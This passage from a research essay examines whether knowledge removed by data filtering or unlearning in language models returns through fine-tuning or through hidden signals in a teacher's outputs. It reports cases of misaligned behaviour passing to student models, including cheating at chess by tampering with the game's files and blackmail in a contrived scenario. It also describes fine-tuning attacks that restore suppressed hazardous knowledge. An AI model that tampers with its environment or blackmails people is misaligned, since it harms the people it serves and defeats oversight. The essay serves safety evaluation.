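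Such a test could detect a very weak signal. Guessing on 1,000 four-choice questions gives an average score of 25%, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A score of 30% would be more than three standard deviations above that, yet it corresponds to only about 9 bits of information about the answers, out of the 2,000 needed to know every town.

A negative result would mean little if the training settings did not allow subliminal learning. Each teacher should therefore also have an animal preference known to transfer in that model. If the students acquired the preference but learned none of the towns, this would be good evidence that training on the numbers can select a disposition under those conditions but cannot teach a body of facts.

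The same design could test skills by replacing the towns with an invented cipher. It could also use stronger signals, such as the teacher's full output probabilities or the trained steering vectors that *Subliminal Steering* uses to make transfer more robust. If facts transferred only with the full probabilities, the sampled text would be limiting transfer, rather than what a student can learn from a teacher.

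## Judging knowledge recovery in models trained on filtered data

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose hacking ability it had deliberately reduced (Baptista, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning environments, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The model scored 81% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

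If a customer fine-tunes a filtered model on ordinary company documents and the model's score on the filtered subject rises, the training may have reactivated leftover knowledge, or the documents may have covered the subject.

Many developers may face this problem. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, call filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. The developer Thinking Machines, however, describes removing specialised dangerous knowledge through data curation as an open research question in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues complained that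 developers who reported filtering did not describe their methods, how much data they removed or what effect this had.

### Five possible causes

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Rescore the models from before and after training with several prompts, in both multiple-choice and cloze formats, without search tools | The gain disappears |
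| Relevant content in the new data | Replace the documents that help with test questions and repeat the training | The gain disappears |
| Information hidden in a teacher's outputs | Have a teacher without the knowledge answer the same prompts, and train on its answers | The gain disappears although the prompts are the same |
| Text the filter missed | Search the pretraining data for each tested fact | The gain is mostly on facts that appear there |
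| Inference from permitted knowledge | Separate questions that an expert could work out from questions about arbitrary facts | The gain is mostly on questions that can be worked out |

The developer should first check for measurement error, and then for relevant content in the training data. For the second check, the developer should replace the suspect documents rather than delete them, to keep the number of training steps the same. Another run that replaces an equal number of random documents shows how much the score varies anyway. A keyword search will miss some suspect documents, because background text can help with a question without containing its answer.

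If a model wrote the training data, reading the data is not enough to rule out that a student learned from it. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) used a language model to look for traces of a teacher's destructive habits that a keyword filter had missed. The language model removed one of 1,200 records, and the average transfer to students was 41.8%, compared with 35.5% without this extra filter. Removing that record moved one student from 8.8% to 27.8%, so each check needs several training runs.

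Changing the teacher is a better check. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviours that Google's Gemini acquired in fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with another teacher's removed these two behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not. Besides removing the old teacher's influence, the new answers may have taught a competing behaviour. For a knowledge test, the two teachers should therefore be as similar as possible apart from their knowledge of the filtered subject, and the developer should replace all the answers.

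Filter leaks are harder to rule out. O'Brien and colleagues' filter looks for two blocked terms, so it can miss a hazardous fact mentioned once in an article on another subject. They came to see removing too little as a more common problem than removing too much. To check for leaks, the developer can search the remaining pretraining data for the tested facts, including paraphrases, and compare the gains on facts that appear there with the gains on facts that don't. The developer can also compare two models trained on data filtered with different strictness, because leaked knowledge should produce a larger gain in the model whose data was filtered less strictly.

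Even a perfect filter leaves facts in the training data from which a capable model can infer some of the missing ones. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, because a model that can write sound code already knows much of what it needs to recognise unsound code. Training that improves its general reasoning could raise its score without reviving or adding any fact about hacking. Such a gain doesn't fit neatly into either reactivation or transmission, because the weights already held the premises but not the conclusion.

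Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning also helps models recall stored facts, so preventing a model from reasoning before it answers does not separate inference from recall. Questions about arbitrary facts, such as the name of a particular laboratory strain, are more useful because a model can't deduce the answers from general biology. A gain on these questions therefore points to a leak, relevant content or a teacher.

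### A worked example

All the scores in this example are invented. A developer has an unfiltered model, a copy of it that has undergone unlearning, and a filtered model pretrained from scratch. The test has 1,000 four-choice biology questions, without any that a model could guess from their wording. The developer trains a fresh copy of each model in three ways:

- on human-written articles about sport and history
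- on mathematics problems with random rewards
- on the unfiltered model's answers to cooking questions, including the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens

| Invented scores (%) | Before training | After human text | After random rewards | After the teacher's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 64 | 64 | 65 | 64 |
| Unlearned model | 30 | 60 | 41 | 61 |
| Filtered model | 28 | 28 | 29 | 34 |

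Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the unfiltered model's scores show no clear change. The training therefore probably didn't just teach the models to take the test. In the last column, the unfiltered model is trained on its own outputs, so a large change there would have been a warning sign.

The unlearned model's recovered fraction after training on human text is (60 − 30) ÷ (64 − 30), or about 0.88. The filtered model gained nothing from the same articles, so almost all of this recovery is reactivation. Training with random rewards recovered 11 ÷ 34, or about 0.32. This gain also points to reactivation, because random rewards contain no information about biology. However, a single run's result could be due to chance, so the developer should repeat it with other random seeds.

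The filtered model's rise from 28% to 34% is the hardest result to interpret. It could come from hidden information, biology that slipped into the cooking answers, or leaked knowledge that only this kind of training brought out. Suppose the developer gets answers to the cooking questions from another filtered model, pretrained from a different random start, and training on those answers gives 29%. That would mean most of the gain depended on the unfiltered teacher. The filtered student would be a poor replacement teacher because a model learns almost nothing from its own probabilities.

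The remaining difference of 5 points is about 2.4 standard errors if the two scores are independent, so this result also needs to be replicated. Even if the difference is real, it would represent little knowledge. By the formula for four-choice questions, a rise from 28% to 34% represents about 26 bits, out of 2,000 in the full answer key.

Other patterns would support other conclusions:

| Pattern | What it would show | What it would not show |
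|---|---|---|
| All three models gain about equally | Training probably improved test-taking or general ability | Whether the unlearned or filtered model stores hazardous knowledge |
| Only the unlearned model gains from human text | Unlearning left knowledge in its weights | How the filtered model would respond to a teacher |
| The filtered model gains from human text | The filter leaked, the model inferred answers or the text was relevant | Which of these happened |
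| The filtered model gains from random rewards | The rewards did not supply the answers | Whether the model recalled leaked facts or reasoned better |
| The filtered model gains only from the unfiltered teacher, and changing the teacher removes the gain | The teacher's outputs probably carried the information | Whether other facts or teachers would have the same effect |
| The filtered model never gains | None of the three methods worked with these settings | That its weights contain nothing on the subject |

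### Why recovery after unlearning does not predict recovery after filtering

An unlearned model can recover quickly because further training only has to undo the suppression of knowledge it already has. The same training can't restore knowledge in a filtered model that never learned the subject. Recovery in an unlearned model is therefore weak evidence of how a filtered model will respond, even if their starting scores are similar.

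Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, fine-tuned both unlearned and filtered models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. On the cloze version of WMDP-Bio, a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU rose from 28.07% to 36.25%, while one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models rose from 24.63% to 25.19%. The two models have different architectures and training data, so they are not a matched pair, but the result agrees with the earlier WikiText experiment.

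Ordinary fine-tuning can also restore unlearned knowledge in newer models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) fine-tuned an RMU version of Intern-S2 on 250 million tokens of ordinary data, and its biology score rose from 37.4% to 82.0%. The original model scored 84.5% after the same training, so the recovered fraction is (82.0 − 37.4) ÷ (84.5 − 37.4), or about 0.95.

The paper's own method applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. It moves the hazardous knowledge into particular subnetworks, keeps those subnetworks in place during fine-tuning and deletes them before delivery. The resulting Intern-S2 model scored 55.0%. A low starting score does not guarantee a low final score. With another model, Gemma 4, RMU gave a lower score than this method before fine-tuning (29.2% against 33.6%) but a higher one at the end (60.8%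 against 41.3%).

Filtered models can still learn the missing subject from relevant data. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans. Fine-tuning on the removed virus families restored their performance, and the computing time cost about $80 even for the largest model, which had three billion weights.

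O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models were much harder to restore, and still trailed the unfiltered model after training on about 305 million tokens of relevant papers. This may be partly because a protein model trains on the same kind of sequences it has to predict, while a language model has to extract facts from papers and apply them to new questions. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing time. They point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that genuinely hazardous material could be harder to assemble.

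### What an unfiltered teacher could add

A filtered model's resistance to Wikipedia articles does not show how it would respond to an unfiltered teacher, because those articles do not depend on what any model knows. But a teacher that had learned a different fact about a virus would have slightly different weights, which could slightly change the probabilities it gives to words about football.

A student can learn a new skill from such traces. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) invented a skill that no model could have met in pretraining, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network with 420 weights. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 50,000 examples of this task. This teacher continued 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers removed any text that contained digits or words from the task, and trained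 the student, another copy of the original model, on the rest.

They measured success with R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that a model's predictions explain:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens | 0.38 |
| Best straight-line formula | 0.27 |
| Student trained on the teacher's sampled text | 0.00 |

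The original model almost never answered in the required format of four whole numbers, so practice with the format explains some of the student's improvement. But the student also achieved a higher R² than the straight-line formula, which format practice can't explain. This shows that the student learned something about the random network's more complicated behaviour. The effect was weaker with two other random networks. With sampled text alone, the student learned the format but not the skill, so the result depends heavily on the form in which a developer receives a teacher's outputs.

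Training on sampled text did improve a skill that the model already had. Qwen originally counted the letters in a list of words correctly only 27.3% of the time. After training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, one student reached 59.8%. In a matched comparison with a different training setup, a student reached 44.1% with the letter-counting teacher's answers and 26.6% with the original model's answers to the same prompts. A filtered model with leaked knowledge could improve in a similar way, and someone using the change-of-teacher check would then attribute the gain to the teacher even though much of the ability was already in the student.

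None of these experiments tested a body of separate facts, such as facts about a virus, where knowing one may not help with the next. The random network follows one fixed rule, so a student that learns part of the rule can apply it to every question.

### Do the two models share weights?

The mathematical guarantee behind subliminal learning applies when the teacher is a small training step away from the student. Dubiński and colleagues roughly met this condition by fine-tuning their teachers from the student's own base model. A teacher trained on unfiltered data usually won't meet it. Even if a developer pretrains the filtered and unfiltered models from the same random weights, training on hundreds of billions of tokens from different documents will separate them. A teacher from another company will probably have different starting weights and a different architecture.

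The two models would be closer if the developer pretrained one model on general text, copied it, and filtered only the data for the last stage of one copy's training. They would be closer still if the teacher were the filtered model fine-tuned on the missing subject.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much these differences matter. They gave teachers a preference for an animal and trained students on the teachers' number lists. A run counted as a success if the student gave the animal's name a higher probability than every control student did. For OLMo models with about one billion weights, the results were:

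| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different pretraining data | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same pretraining data | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different starting weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 |

The second row is the closest to a filtered student with an unfiltered teacher. Chance alone would rarely make more than about 5% of the runs in that row succeed, so the row shows real transfer, though much weaker than between copies of one model. Sharing the starting weights gave no advantage once the pretraining data differed. The row may understate the transfer between a filtered and an unfiltered model, because their data could be more than 90% the same.

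When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of sampled numbers, preferences transferred in all four conditions, and transfer wasn't consistently stronger when the teacher and student were copies of the same model. However, the probabilities included those for animal names, and transfer fell sharply in the experiments where Tang and colleagues removed the names from the training signal. Swapping the teacher and student could also change the result considerably, so a failed transfer between one pair of models doesn't rule out transfer between another pair.

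The guarantee therefore does not cover a filtered student and an unfiltered teacher in most practical cases, but this does not rule out transfer. Tang and colleagues tested only simple preferences, for animals and to a lesser extent for trees and colours. Both models already had a concept of the animal, whereas a filtered student may lack any concept to attach a missing fact to.

Image classifiers provide a closer case of missing knowledge. In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*, Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained students on a teacher's output probabilities for unlabelled images. When some of those images came from outside the teacher's training domains, the student also learned to classify images from a domain that only the teacher had seen. The domains shared classes, so the student was extending categories such as "cat" to new kinds of picture, which is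 easier than learning unfamiliar facts.

### Distillation to remove knowledge

Developers can also distil from a teacher that lacks the knowledge. Shang and colleagues used a filtered model as the teacher and Zephyr-7B, which had the hazardous biology knowledge, as the student. The student generated continuations of biology texts, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. After distillation, the student scored 31.32% on the cloze test, and fine-tuning on GSM8K raised this only to 31.97%. The RMU version started lower, at 28.07%, but gained about 8 points from the same fine-tuning.

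The student lost more general ability than the RMU model did. It averaged 51.4% on four general tests, compared with 56.9% for the RMU model, and scored 17.9% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, compared with 32.5%. The student's stability is also limited evidence that its biology knowledge was gone, because fine-tuning on mathematics problems is a weak test of recovery. Training on part of the hazardous subject and then asking about withheld facts would be a much stronger test.

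*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts with an unlearned teacher model, whose weights may still store the suppressed knowledge, and trains a randomly initialized student to imitate it. The researchers compared how quickly the student and a model trained on filtered data relearned the removed subjects, which were Korean and certain arithmetic operations. The students had at most 500 million weights. O'Brien and colleagues say the results support conclusions similar to their own about how lasting such gaps in knowledge are.

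If the teacher's latent knowledge passed easily into the student, distillation would give little protection. But starting the student from new random weights makes hidden transfer less likely, so the result is weaker evidence about a student that starts from an earlier checkpoint of its teacher.

Apparently, nobody has yet taken a model whose training data was filtered to remove certain facts, trained it on an unfiltered teacher's outputs about unrelated things, and tested it on the missing facts. A developer who relies on such a teacher would need to run that experiment, using invented facts in place of hazardous ones for safety.

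### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can use hazardous information in its prompt without having stored it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly matched the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

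Search tools can therefore cause errors in an audit. If the model can look up answers during the test, its score may rise because it has become better at searching, even if its weights contain no more knowledge of biology.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail even when the prompt contained the answer. But that protection came from training after pretraining, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstracts. When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, the model's ability to use supplied information can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge.

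### Facts and dispositions

Filtering seems to work better against precise knowledge than against dispositions, such as a willingness to write abuse or help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another project had pretrained on data with harmful text filtered out. Unlike their own biology models, these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt with enough examples of harmful answers could overcome their safeguards.

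O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove most sources of a scientific fact because the fact is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. A disposition requires no such precise knowledge, because a model can produce an insult from ordinary vocabulary, and general practice in following instructions prepares it to follow a harmful one. Some researchers also think that a model needs to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to dispositions but not to technical facts.

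Shang and colleagues' main experiment may seem to contradict this, but the model they studied, SafeLM, had been taught a safe disposition during pretraining, which is different from never having seen a harmful one. Its pretraining data included refusal dialogues and articles explaining why certain content was harmful, as well as unsafe documents that its developers had rewritten. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, SafeLM complied with 0.80% of harmful requests, compared with 14.16% for an ordinarily pretrained model that had received the same safety training.

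SafeLM was also weak, scoring 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Weakness alone probably doesn't explain its safety, since a student that learned from it scored 48.4% on MMLU and complied with only 5.16% of harmful requests after the same fine-tuning.

Dispositions are also the traits that teacher models have most often passed on through unrelated outputs. Dubiński and colleagues altered a teacher's internal activations so that it cheated at chess by tampering with the game's files, then trained students on lists of numbers it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of control teachers. A developer who filters pretraining data and later trains on another model's outputs should therefore test for unwanted dispositions separately, because knowledge tests don't measure them.
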